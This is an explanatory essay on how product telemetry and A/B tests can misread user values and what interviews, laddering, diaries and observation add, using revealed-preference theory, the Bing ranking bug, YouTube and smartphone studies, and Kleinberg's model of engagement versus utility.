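# What behavioral telemetry misses about user values and what qualitative research captures

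## How usage data becomes a claim about what users want

Software companies have two main ways of finding out what their users want. Behavioral telemetry automatically records what people do in a product, such as what they click, how long they stay, what they buy or send back, and whether they return. Qualitative research collects people's reasons and circumstances through open-ended methods such as interviews, observation and diaries. Surveys fall between the two, because they ask people for their own account, as interviews do, but put fixed questions to many people and produce numbers.

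Online products rely mostly on telemetry. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* explains that news, music, shopping and social media sites choose what to show each person largely by predicting what that person will click, like, share or buy. The industry calls these reactions engagement. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) find that nearly all such systems assume that what users do shows what they want.

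In a hypothetical example, a recipe app offers a weekly meal plan. One user's log shows that she visited the plan on four Sundays, for about forty seconds each time, and never opened a recipe. A researcher who visits her on the fifth Sunday watches her copy the shopping list onto paper for her father, who has diabetes, cooks for himself and doesn't own a smartphone. The log was accurate, but a product team could have read it as a sign that she likes the plan, because she keeps coming back, or that it disappoints her, because she leaves quickly without opening a recipe. Neither reading would have revealed that she was using the plan to help her father. The researcher, however, can't tell from this visit how many other users are like her.

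### From a tap to a launch decision

Suppose the company now wants to know whether to move the meal-plan button to the top of the screen. It starts by logging taps. When someone taps the button, the app sends a server a short record containing an identifier, the time and the button's name. The company assumes that these records match what people did, but this is wrong more often than one might think. Websites have commonly logged clicks with a beacon, an invisible one-pixel image that the page requests from the server, and the browser may leave the page before the request gets through. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a paper by Microsoft engineers about puzzling test results, describes a change that made the browser run a little extra code whenever someone clicked a search result. The code slowed people down slightly, yet recorded clicks went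 up. People were not clicking more often; the delay had given more of the beacons time to arrive.

Logging also counts each identifier as one person. When people do not sign in, the identifier is usually a cookie, a small file in the browser. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) point out in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* that a person who switches to another device or browser, or deletes the cookie, then counts as a new user.

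Analysts next add the events up into a metric. For the recipe app, this might be the share of users who open the meal plan at least once in two weeks, say 10%. Every metric depends on someone's decisions about what to count, even when those decisions are sensible. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a session begins with a query and ends after thirty minutes without activity, and the same query typed twice in a row within thirty minutes counts once. Adding events up also hides the differences between them. The woman copying a list for her father adds one to the total, and so does a man who hit the button by accident. Analysts work on the assumption that more of the counted event means more of whatever they care about.

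The next step is the comparison. Skipping it and only checking whether people who use a feature are happier or more loyal customers can mislead. Kohavi and Longbotham give the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where users who see more error messages and suffer more crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. Heavy users run into more crashes and also tend to stay, so the correlation doesn't mean that crashes make people loyal.

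An A/B test removes this kind of confusion by random assignment. Software puts each user by lot into group A, which keeps the existing screen, or group B, which gets the new one, and it keeps them there on every visit. The estimated effect is the difference between the two group means:

effect = X̄(B) − X̄(A)

X̄ is the average of the metric in a group. For a yes-or-no metric such as "opened the meal plan", each user counts as 1 or 0, so the average is the share who opened it.

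Two groups will differ a little by chance even if the screens are identical, so the team has to work out beforehand how many users it needs. The usual rule of thumb, for each group, is

n = 16σ²/δ²

where σ² is the variance of the metric across users and δ is the smallest change that the team wants to be able to detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. Experimenters usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of catching a difference of size δ when there is one. Together these require δ to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The difference between two group means has variance 2σ²/n, and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² ≈ 15.7 times σ²/δ², which people round up.

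A metric made of ones and zeros with a 10% average has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the team wants to detect a rise from 10% to 10.2%, δ is 0.002, and the rule gives 16 × 0.09 / 0.000004 = 360,000 users per group. Detecting a rise to 11% takes only 14,400 per group. Because the formula squares δ, halving the change the team wants to detect quadruples the number of users required.

A 0.2-point rise among 360,000 users means that about 720 more of them opened the meal plan at least once in two weeks. The test can show that the new screen caused this increase, but not whether those 720 people were glad they opened the plan, and a larger sample would not change that.

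The causal claim requires that the two groups not influence each other, which is hard to guarantee in a social network, where people in group B send things to people in group A. The effect measured in the test must also resemble the lasting effect. People may try a button because it is new, or need time to get used to it, and companies that worry about this can run the experiment longer.

Finally, someone decides whether to launch. Most changes help some metrics and hurt others, so Kohavi and Longbotham tell organizations to agree in advance on an overall evaluation criterion, a single measure that accounts for the trade-offs. They want it to respond within a couple of weeks and still predict long-term goals, and they admit that finding such a measure is the hard part. One test at Bing put extra links in advertisements. Revenue rose, but the ads took up more room, pages loaded more slowly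 and measures of user engagement fell. Bing offset the extra space by showing fewer ads per query. The feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, with what the engineers called neutral user impact.

"Neutral user impact" in that sentence means that certain numbers did not fall. Similarly, by the time someone at the recipe company puts the result on a slide, "more people opened the plan" will probably have become "users want the plan at the top". The experiment supports the first statement, but the second also requires a premise about how behavior relates to wishes that economists have debated since the 1930s.

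### Revealed preference

Economists used to explain purchases by utility, the satisfaction a good gives its buyer, but nobody could measure it. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), the economist Paul Samuelson argued that once utility had been discredited as a psychological idea, it could explain behavior only circularly: people buy what has the most utility for them, and we know it has the most utility because they bought it. He complained that even the most modern theory of the day still showed "vestigial traces" of the concept, and he proposed starting from the purchases themselves.

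The core of the theory is a consistency condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket X when basket Y was affordable, the shopper must not buy Y on another occasion when X is affordable. Suppose tea costs $1 and coffee $2, and a shopper spends $10 on four teas and three coffees. Six teas and two coffees would also have cost $10, so the shopper has revealed a preference for the first basket. If tea then rises to $2, coffee falls to $1, and the shopper buys six teas and two coffees for $14, the shopper has violated the condition, because the first basket would have cost only $11. An observer can detect the violation from prices and receipts, without any information about the shopper's pleasure.

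Ten years later, in *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference* (1948), Samuelson gave the idea its standard wording, that the individual "by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern". He added a condition that people tend to drop when quoting him, "if there is such a consistent pattern". Someone with conflicting wishes may not have such a pattern. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a party guest eats the whole bowl of chips while hoping the host will take it away.

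Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, shows that revealed preference is a family of sharply different theories, so there is no single account of what a shopper's choices reveal. On the strictest reading, choice comes first and a preference ordering is merely a formal way of writing choices down. Older theories started with preference and treated choice as following from it, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains. But Samuelson also wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*.

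I think much of the confusion about usage data comes from switching between two readings of claims like "users prefer the new screen." The claim may mean only that more users tapped a button on the new screen, which the data support but which is no reason to expect happier users. It may also mean that the new screen suits users better, which might be a good reason to launch it but goes beyond the data.

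### Sen's objection

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticized the inference from what people choose to what they want in two papers, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). He argued, roughly, that the same choice can come from different motives, so an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell what the motive was. In a later example, a guest faces a bowl with one apple left and takes nothing, out of good manners. Had there been two apples, the guest would have taken one. An observer who didn't know about the manners would see someone who prefers nothing to an apple and also prefers an apple to nothing.

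*Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists the three kinds of motive that Sen separates in *Rational Fools*: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sympathy, in Sen's sense, is concern for others that affects one's own welfare, as when their suffering makes one miserable. Commitment is acting for a reason that doesn't depend on one's own welfare, and sometimes acting against it. The woman with the shopping list might copy it out because she wants her father to stop phoning her about groceries (self-interest), because she is happier when he eats well (sympathy), or because she promised her mother that she would, and does it even on Sundays when it ruins her evening (commitment). The app records the same forty seconds in each case. If her father moved in with a neighbor who cooked, she might feel released, pleased for him, or still bound by the promise,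 depending on her motive. A company deciding whether to build a "send this list to someone" button would benefit from knowing which motive she has.

In a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, Sen complained that economic theory requires one preference ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what ought to happen, and describe what they actually do. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" and answered that someone with no use for distinctions among them "must be a bit of a fool".

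A preference is a ranking of options. An observer can infer it from choices (revealed preference), or a person can report it in words or on a scale (stated preference). A person's values are what they consider, on reflection, worth having or doing, including reasons that apply beyond the choice at hand. Welfare is how well the person's life goes, whether or not their choices promote it. A nurse who takes an unpaid extra shift for a sick colleague and a smoker who lights up while wishing to quit both make choices that leave them worse off. But the nurse values what the shift achieves, while the smoker, on reflection, sees no worth in the cigarette, so anyone who wanted to help would treat the two people quite differently.

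Sen's objection still allows choices to be evidence of something beyond the choices themselves, and other evidence may bear on the same thing. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, make this point against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who had argued that only choices should count in testing economic theories. Dietrich and List draw a comparison with archaeologists, who dig up pots and pans but whose theories are about how people lived, so they would also use a letter from the period. They see no principled reason for economists to rule out what people say. They note that in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi had already named both people's actual choices and their expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction as indicators of utility.

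### The case for telemetry

Telemetry's defenders can accept most of this and still prefer their own evidence, first because it covers more people. A log includes nearly everyone who uses the product, including the many who would never answer a survey or give up an afternoon to a researcher. Large sites test on hundreds of thousands or millions of users at a time. Logging also requires far less of users than an hour's interview, although Kohavi and colleagues report that some Microsoft sites once delayed each click by an average of about 400 milliseconds while waiting for the tracking beacon to return.

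Buying something also requires giving up money, and staying requires giving up time, whereas a person can tell an interviewer they would pay for a feature without giving up anything.

For claims about causation, Kohavi and Longbotham borrow a ranking of evidence from medicine. It places randomized experiments near the top, below only systematic reviews of such experiments, and puts anecdotes and expert opinion at the bottom. Experiments also catch effects too small for anyone to notice and side effects that nobody thought to look for. An interviewee can explain why she uses the meal plan, but she can hardly know whether she would have opened it if the button had been an inch lower.

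I think the most persuasive argument for relying on usage data, and the one that any advocate of interviews has to answer, is how often product teams' ideas fail when tested. Only about one in three ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the metric it was meant to improve. At Google, about 10% of some 12,000 experiments in 2009 led to business changes. The people who proposed these ideas were professionals, and some of them had surely done their research. But these figures measure how often an idea moved the chosen metric. A feature that people valued would count as a failure if it didn't lead them to use the product more.

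When the criterion is good, the results can be impressive. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), Kohavi's textbook with Diane Tang and Ya Xu, describes a test of a new layout for the titles of Bing's ads. A few hours into the test, suspiciously high revenue set off an automatic alert, but there was no error. Revenue had risen by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the gain held up when the team repeated the experiment several times over a long period. The key measures of user experience did not significantly worsen. The chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*, explains that revenue alone would have been a bad criterion, because a company could raise it by plastering the site with ads.

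### The Bing ranking bug

Kohavi and colleagues describe a Bing experiment in which a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. These measures were related to the two leading long-term goals of Bing's executives, its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, which many projects had incentives to raise.

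When search results get worse, people who do not find what they want try again with different words, and each attempt counts as another query. The ads have not got worse, so they look relatively useful next to the poor results. People click on them more, and advertisers pay for those clicks.

To see where the metric went wrong, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of distinct queries into three factors:

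queries per month = (users per month) × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

An A/B test cannot provide information about the first factor, the number of users, because the experimenters set the size of each group. The second, sessions per user, should rise when the search engine improves, because satisfied people are expected to return more often. A rise in the third, queries per session, may mean that people are struggling, while a fall may mean that they found the answer at once or gave up. Kohavi and colleagues want it to fall, provided that people still complete their task, but they concede that tasks are hard to measure.

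An invented example shows how the total can mislead. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month, with two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. Poor results push queries per session to 2.2, and the total rises 10%, to 22,000. If annoyance later reduces sessions from ten to nine, the total falls to 19,800, lower than at the start. A short test could easily end before that happens. Kohavi and colleagues expect such a decline in the long run, by analogy with a shop that raises its prices and gradually loses customers to competitors. Their expectation is reasonable, but they report no measurement of it for the bug.

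People knew that the results were poor because the engineers had found a bug and could see what it did to the page. If the same ranking had come from a deliberate change that its designers believed in, the same two numbers would have looked like a success.

Kohavi and colleagues' remedy was a better behavioral metric. They made sessions per user a key component of Bing's criterion and advised against using queries or revenue without other constraints. This seems right for a search engine, since a dissatisfied user can switch to a rival in seconds. The metric would be useless for a payroll system that employees have to log into every Friday, and even at Bing it rests on an assumption about why people return. Kohavi and Longbotham also report that detecting a given percentage change in sessions per user generally takes more users than it does for other metrics, and that running the test longer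 does not help the way it does for click-through rate (clicks per page viewed).

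## How interviews and observation bring out reasons and values

A company that tracks how often people come back still has to guess why. An interviewer can ask them, and an observer can sometimes see the reason, as when the researcher watched the recipe app's user copy out a shopping list for her father. Researchers have developed several procedures for such visits, which differ mainly in how much people have to remember and how far the researcher sets the topics beforehand.

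### Watching people and asking them

The kitchen visit is a small example of contextual inquiry. The researcher watches people work in their usual setting and asks about each step as it comes up, much as an apprentice learns from a master. Researchers arrive with a topic but no fixed list of questions, and the team later turns their notes into diagrams. *Contextual Design* (Beyer and Holtzblatt, 2023) describes a physical model, which shows how the surroundings support the work, and an artifact model, which shows how people use and structure the things they work with. Here the main artifact would be the handwritten list. If the woman had left out the sugary items, or put the rest in the order of the shop's aisles, a designer could learn something from the list that isn't in a forty-second log.

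Researchers can observe people through video instead of in person. For *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive*, researchers collected over 200 hours of first-person video of people going about their day, then interviewed them about the footage. They wanted to know what people were doing before they reached for their phones and what else they were doing while using them, which the phone's own data can't show.

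In a think-aloud session, people say what is going through their minds while they use a product, often on tasks the researcher has set. The researcher learns where participants hesitated, misread something or gave up, and what they had expected to happen. Participants hardly need to remember anything, but having to talk may change how they do the task.

Critical-incident interviews rely on memory, but only of one event. The psychologist John Flanagan developed the technique in 1954, and *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* presents it as a way to gather descriptions of real events at work. An interviewer would ask a user about the last time the meal plan let her down, what led up to that, what she did and how it turned out, rather than whether the plan is useful. Her account would include causes, but the method misses uneventful use, which is most use.

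In diary studies, people describe their experiences over days or weeks. In *Fünf Tage ohne Smartphone* ("Five Days Without a Smartphone"), Kohout and Schumann had eleven people keep diaries for ten days, five days with their phones and five without, and interviewed them afterwards. The 210 entries let the researchers compare how the same people felt with and without their phones.

Experience sampling is a very short survey repeated many times. An app interrupts people during the day and asks a few short questions about what they are doing right then. People answer within seconds, so they have little time to forget, but most of their answers are ratings and ticked boxes.

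In an ordinary survey, everyone answers the same questions once. The researcher has to choose the categories in advance, as engineers do when they decide which events to log. If the recipe company offers "saves time", "healthy" and "cheap" as reasons for using the meal plan, the woman will tick one of them or "other", and her father won't appear in the results. Some surveys let people answer in their own words, which makes them more like interviews, but the researcher still can't ask what an answer meant.

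### One interview, from a list to a value

Laddering is an interview technique for getting from a product's features to a person's values. According to *Laddering*, in The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, it goes back to a 1965 dissertation by Dennis Hinkle, who thought the distinctions people draw get their meaning from what they imply. Market researchers took it up, and Reynolds and Gutman (1988) wrote out the steps in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*.

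The interviewer first asks the person to draw a distinction, for example by naming three products and asking how two of them are alike and differ from the third. After the person says which side of the distinction they prefer, the interviewer asks, "Why is that important to you?", and repeats the question about each answer. The answers should move from attributes of the product to consequences for the person and then to values. One woman in a study of salty snacks said that flavored chips have a strong taste, so she eats fewer of them, which keeps her from getting fat and gives her a better figure, and that matters for her self-esteem.

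In an invented interview with the woman who uses the recipe app, the interviewer names the app, a cookbook and a cooking show. The woman says the app is different because it puts all the ingredients in one list, and she likes that. When the interviewer asks why it matters, she says, "I can copy it out in one go." The interviewer asks why that matters, and she says, "I don't know. It's just handy."

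People often get stuck at this point. Reynolds and Gutman advise asking what would happen without the thing in question, so the interviewer asks what she would do if the app had no list. She says, "I'd probably end up doing Dad's shopping for him." The interviewer asks what would be wrong with that. "He'd eat whatever I bought," she says. "This way he goes himself, and he decides." The interviewer then asks why it is important that he decides, and she answers, "It's his life. Being ill doesn't mean other people get to run it."

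The ladder runs from an attribute through three consequences to a value:

one list of ingredients → she can copy it quickly → her father does his own shopping → he decides what he eats → respect for his independence

If the interviewer had stopped at "handy", the company might have decided that she wants to save time and offered to deliver groceries to her father's door. Delivery would save time, but it would defeat her purpose in using the list. A button that prints the list in large type would suit her better.

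"It's his life," in her last answer, sounds like what Sen calls commitment, a reason that doesn't depend on how she feels. But it may be what he calls sympathy, if she finds it painful to see him unhappy. The interviewer can ask whether she would still want him to do the shopping if he didn't care either way.

A weakness of laddering is that the interviewer keeps going until a value turns up. Reynolds and Gutman reproduce an exchange about wine coolers (a fizzy mix of wine and fruit juice) in which someone sees no benefit in the carbonation. The interviewer stays silent. The person then thinks of a benefit, and a few questions later describes the drink as a reward for finishing a chore. This may be a real reason the person had never put into words, or something said to fill the silence, and we can't tell which from the transcript. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Latticing*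 that people often struggle to state their motives even when asked. People can also be wrong about their motives. One useful check is to look for behavior that would count against the ladder. If the woman accepted a free delivery service for her father without a second thought, what she said about his independence would be less convincing.

The method is also slow. A session typically takes 60 to 75 minutes, and about a quarter of people can't produce more than one ladder.

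### Turning transcripts into themes

To make a large set of transcripts manageable, researchers attach a short label, or code, to each passage that bears on their question, and then group the codes into themes. In Reynolds and Gutman's wine-cooler example, "not too tired", "not too drunk" and "don't say dumb things" all get the code "avoid negatives of alcohol". A code needs to be broad enough to cover similar answers from different people but narrow enough to preserve what they meant.

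For laddering, the analyst next counts how often each element leads to each other element, and draws a map of the links that enough people made. With 50 or 60 people, the cutoff is usually three to five mentions. Adding up interviews this way loses some information about individuals, much as adding up clicks does, so the map can contain a chain that nobody expressed. If four people say that a filling drink makes them drink less, and four others say that drinking less makes it easier to socialize, the map will show a path from "filling" to "socialize".

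Researchers can change their codes during analysis. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 while they arranged a news feed for a fictional person and explained their choices. The initial codebook had 17 sub-codes, drawn from the research questions and the interview plan. Two researchers separately coded the same transcript, compared results, merged some codes and added others for things they had not anticipated. They repeated this with a second transcript and ended with 30 sub-codes. A researcher can reread transcripts with a new code in mind, but an engineer who realizes halfway through an experiment that the app should have logged something else can't go back and collect that data.

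### Which phone use feels meaningless

*What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?* (Lukoff, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which 45 American adults installed an Android app that logged their phone use for two weeks, recording 86,402 app uses. The researchers also used experience sampling and interviews, so readers can see fairly well what each method contributed.

The log contained each app's name, its category in Google's app store, and the date, time and duration of each use. The researchers could have used the log alone to rank apps by popularity and find out when people picked up their phones.

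The experience sampling covered 9,318 of those uses. The app asked people at the start of a use, during it or just after it whether they had a specific goal or were browsing and passing the time, and which of five types of use it was, such as communication or entertainment. People asked just after a use also rated how meaningful the time had been on a seven-point scale. Browsing social media without interacting scored about 0.67 points lower than productive use, and entertainment about 0.56 lower. Using the phone out of habit, rather than for a purpose, lowered the rating by another 0.68 points.

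The answers also showed that it is hard to tell from an app's name what someone is using it for. People described their Facebook use as passive browsing in 54% of samples and as communication in 25%. Google listed Gmail under communication, but people described their Gmail use as communication in only 31% of samples and as getting information in 39%.

People said they had a specific goal in 65.6% of the samples taken when they opened an app, but in only 51.4% of those taken during use. Lukoff and colleagues conclude that people become less purposeful as they keep using an app. That seems plausible and fits what people told them in interviews, but the sampling may exaggerate the decline. Each prompt concerned a different use, and the later prompts came only when a use had lasted at least 15 seconds. Someone who opened an app, checked one thing and closed it could therefore be counted in the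 first figure but not the second.

The researchers interviewed eleven of the 45 participants for about 45 minutes each. They went through a timeline of the previous 24 hours with each person and asked about particular moments. One man had rated a Facebook session six out of seven for meaning. His daughter had been angry with him for moving out, and after four or five days of silence she had talked to him there. Another participant described scrolling through Facebook as just wasting time. The log would record both as sessions in the same social app.

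Only the interviews revealed what Lukoff and colleagues call micro escapes. A father of three used games and other apps to unwind because he couldn't step outside every time the house got hectic. A man in customer service used his phone to calm down after customers swore at him. The phone use might mean nothing to them, but they valued the break. Others got no relief and couldn't say why they kept using their phones. A rating of how meaningful a session was doesn't separate these cases, because the researchers didn't know to ask about escape when they wrote the questions.

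### Feeling in control on YouTube

Three years later, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) studied a single app in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*. A sense of agency is the experience of being the one who starts one's own actions. The researchers first ran an open-ended survey, which asked 120 American users to name three things about the YouTube app that made them feel most in control of their time and three that made them feel least in control, and to explain each.

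That produced 720 answers. The researchers set aside 112 that had no real content and 141 that weren't about the app's design. The second group included 29 answers about willpower, of which 28 explained why people felt in control and only one why they didn't, so people may have been taking the credit for themselves and giving the app the blame. The remaining 467 answers went into 21 codes. To check that they were using the codes alike, two researchers separately coded the same 50 answers and calculated Cohen's kappa,

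κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree 80% of the time and would agree 26% of the time by chance, their agreement score is (0.80 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26) = 0.73. The researchers also scored 0.73, which by the usual convention counts as substantial agreement. They applied the labels consistently, but they could have done that with badly chosen labels too.

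Recommendations came up most, in 128 answers, and 77% of those were about feeling less in control. So were 87% of the answers about autoplay, which starts another video when one ends. All 39 answers about playlists and all 35 about subscriptions said these gave people more control. People were almost evenly divided on good recommendations. Some liked how well YouTube knew their taste, while others found the suggestions so appealing that they watched longer than they meant to.

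Logs would have made recommendations look very successful, since they drive more than 70% of the time people spend watching YouTube. One person marked videos "Not interested" when they were tempting but not educational. Logs would have misrepresented this as a lack of interest, when the videos' appeal was the reason for marking them.

The survey also has limits. Everyone had to name three things that made them feel less in control, so we can't infer from the answers how many users feel this way. The participants were also heavy users, with a median of 101 minutes a day on YouTube.

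The second part of the study shows why removing recommendations would be a mistake, even though the survey results might seem to support it. In sessions of a little over an hour, 13 users in Seattle thought aloud while demonstrating on their own phones how they used YouTube. They also drew changes that would give them more or less control and ranked the researchers' mockups. They didn't want recommendations in the way when they came for something specific, such as a recipe, but they preferred YouTube to choose when they wanted to relax. One participant said that without recommendations, "I'm in control, but the problem is I'm spending more time." The participants were judging sketches rather than living with a changed app, but their responses showed that the control they wanted depended on why they had opened YouTube, which the survey's counts left out.

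### When to stop, and what a dozen people can show

Interviewers commonly stop at saturation, the point where new conversations no longer add new codes. Recognizing that point takes judgment, and it comes sooner when participants are similar. A dozen young parents may soon repeat each other without telling the researcher anything about people who cook for a sick relative. Other researchers fix the number of interviews beforehand. For the smartphone interviews, Lukoff and colleagues randomly selected twelve people from groups defined by gender and age, and eleven could take part.

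Usability testers, who watch people use a product in order to find its faults, have a formula. If a share p of users would run into a problem during a session, the chance that one participant doesn't is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n participants does is (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of seeing the problem at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 12 participants | 100 participants |
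|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 10% |

The formula assumes that participants are a random sample of users, that they don't influence each other, and that the observer notices the problem when it happens. A team would have to watch about 1,850 people to have an 84% chance of seeing a problem that affects one user in 1,000.

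The 31% in the first row comes from Nielsen and Landauer (1993), *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*. It was the average chance, across the evaluations they analyzed, that one participant or expert reviewer would reveal a given problem. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains that five users will find about 85% of only those problems that affect at least 31% of users, and only on the tasks tested. Many designers have wrongly taken the figure to mean 85% of all problems. Some earlier evidence for small samples had a related flaw, because it didn't count problems that every participant missed. Robert Virzi tested a calendar program on 20 students and a voicemail system on 12 people, and found that four or five participants would reveal about 80% of the problems found by the whole group (Fox, 2015).

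An average also hides rare problems. Suppose half of a product's problems affect 60% of users each and the other half affect 2% each. The average is 31%, so the formula predicts that five participants will reveal 84% of the problems, but they will reveal 99% of the common ones and 10% of the rare ones, or about 54% overall. In Nielsen and Landauer's own data, 15 participants revealed 145 problems in an office suite, and 76 of those problems appeared with only one participant.

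Nielsen and Landauer suggest using results as they come in to decide whether to continue testing. If one session reveals ten problems on average and two sessions together reveal sixteen, the estimated share of all problems that one session reveals, p, is 2 − 16/10 = 0.4. The estimated total is then 10/0.4 = 25, which leaves nine to find. Such estimates are very rough after two or three sessions and fairly steady after about six. Nielsen and Landauer thought that finding problems in usage logs might take data from more users than thinking aloud does.

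The same arithmetic works for reasons if p is the share of users who have the reason and would mention it. Suppose 30% of the people who open the meal plan do so for someone else, and half of them would say so in an interview. Then p is 0.15, and there is an 86% chance that the reason will come up in at least one of twelve interviews. One mention is enough to show that the reason exists, and a product team can then start thinking about what such a person needs.

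Twelve interviews can't show how common the reason is. If three of the twelve people mention it, the 95% confidence interval for the share of users who would mention it runs from about 5% to 57%. If nobody does, the share could still be one in five. The interval is also valid only for a random sample, which interviewers often have good reason to avoid. Kim and colleagues left out people whose clicks on news posts matched what they said they wanted, because the study was about how people explain a mismatch. All 20 of their interviewees had a mismatch, so the sample can't show how many young Americans have one.

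Beyer and Holtzblatt remind design teams to design for the whole market, not just the customers they happened to visit. To do that, the recipe company needs numbers. A survey of about 1,000 randomly chosen users, if they all answered, would estimate the share who use the plan for someone else to within three percentage points. Nobody at the company would have thought to ask this before the kitchen visit.

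## Why the same behavior can express opposite wishes

A survey can tell the recipe company how many people use the meal plan for someone else. It is harder to learn whether people who spend a long time in an app are glad they did, because they may be enjoying it or, like the party guest with the bowl of chips, hoping to be stopped. Kleinberg and colleagues, who came up with the party guest example, also built a mathematical model that shows when time spent is a good guide to what users want.

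Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to know whether bad feeds would persist without greed, which people often blame for them. In their model, the problem remains even though the platform has no interest in advertising money and wants only to make its users better off. The platform can see only how much users consume.

### Two users, one session length

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who looks at items such as posts or videos one after another, with two systems sharing control. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item just seen. With probability p, the item appeals to System 1, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. They call p the moreishness of the content, after the British word for food that makes people want more.

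System 2 is reflective. It gets value v from each item until it has had enough, and nothing from items after that. After each item, the probability that it still wants more is q. Every item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, which would have been worth W.

System 2 can end the session only when system 1 isn't carrying the user along, so a session has two parts. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough. It always includes the opening item, and its average length is 1/(1 − q), which for q = 0.75 is four items. The last of these may then pull the user into an unwanted item, with probability p, and that one may lead to another, again with probability p. On average this adds p/(1 − p) items. So

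average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Each wanted item brings a net gain of v − W, and each unwanted one costs W, which gives

average net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1 for two invented users, Ana and Ben. Ana wants ten items on average (q = 0.9) and has no trouble stopping (p = 0). She gains 2 from each, or 20 in all. Ben wants four items on average (q = 0.75), but his p is 6/7, so he watches about six more that he doesn't want. He gains 8 from the first four and loses 6 on the rest, for a net gain of 2. The platform records an average of ten items watched for both users.

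| | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, p = 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Ben, p = 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Ben, p = 6/7 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Ben, p = 8/9 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Ben, p = 0.9, if he opened the app | 4 | 9 | 13 | −1 |

Making Ben's feed easy to leave would raise his utility from 2 to 8, but an A/B test would show session length falling by 60%, and the team would probably drop the change. A designer who raised p to 8/9 could report a 20% increase in session length, even though the change eliminated all the benefit Ben got from the app.

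At p = 0.9, Ben's sessions would run to 13 items and leave him worse off than staying away would. In the model, System 2 also decides whether to open the app, based on what an average visit is actually worth, so Ben quits. In the platform's data, his use climbs steadily and then drops to zero without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

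More detailed logs would help only in some cases. Ana's sessions vary in length more than Ben's do, so an analyst with enough data might tell the two apart. But a third user might have Ben's values of p and q swapped, with q = 6/7 and p = 0.75. She wants seven items, watches three more, and comes out 11 ahead. The formula for the total treats wanted and unwanted items alike, so her sessions have exactly the same distribution of lengths as Ben's, and no number of recorded sessions would show which user was which.

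### Which changes make engagement a bad guide

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that keeps people longest is not the content that serves them best, the first kind must have either a higher p, or both a higher q and a lower v.

Ben's problem is a higher p, but a higher q combined with a lower v can hurt even people who have perfect self-control. Suppose someone wants to learn how to debone a chicken, and four good videos worth 3 each would teach her, for a net gain of 8. If the platform instead offers a padded series of ten videos worth 1.5 each, and she needs all ten, her gain falls to 5 while her viewing goes up two and a half times. She wanted to watch each one because she still hadn't learned what she came for. The Bing users who typed more queries when the results got worse were in much the same position.

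The news is better when no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same. If p never exceeds α, every v lies within β of some typical value v₀, and the best content for the user would produce sessions of average length T, then a platform that maximizes engagement costs the user at most

2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α and β both 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 10, that comes to about 2.3, out of a possible utility of roughly 20. A platform in this situation could safely rely on session length, but it is hard for the platform to know that it is in this situation because it observes neither p nor v.

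Nor should a platform simply remove everything tempting, because content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable too. Suppose that for Ben every increase of 0.1 in p also raises v by 0.1, starting from v = 3 at p = 0. As p increases, his utility rises from 8 to a peak of 9 at p = 0.5, with sessions of five items. It then falls to zero as his sessions lengthen to almost 16 items. Higher engagement therefore indicates higher utility only until his sessions reach five items.

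A platform can learn something about p by interrupting people. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest reminders to take a break, which give system 2 a chance to leave. Ana would usually carry on after a reminder because she still wants more, but Ben would leave if he had already seen the items he wanted. If many people leave at the reminder, the content is probably moreish. Data on who leaves is still telemetry, but the analyst can interpret it only with a theory of what a break does to people, which has to come from outside the log.

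### The inversion problem

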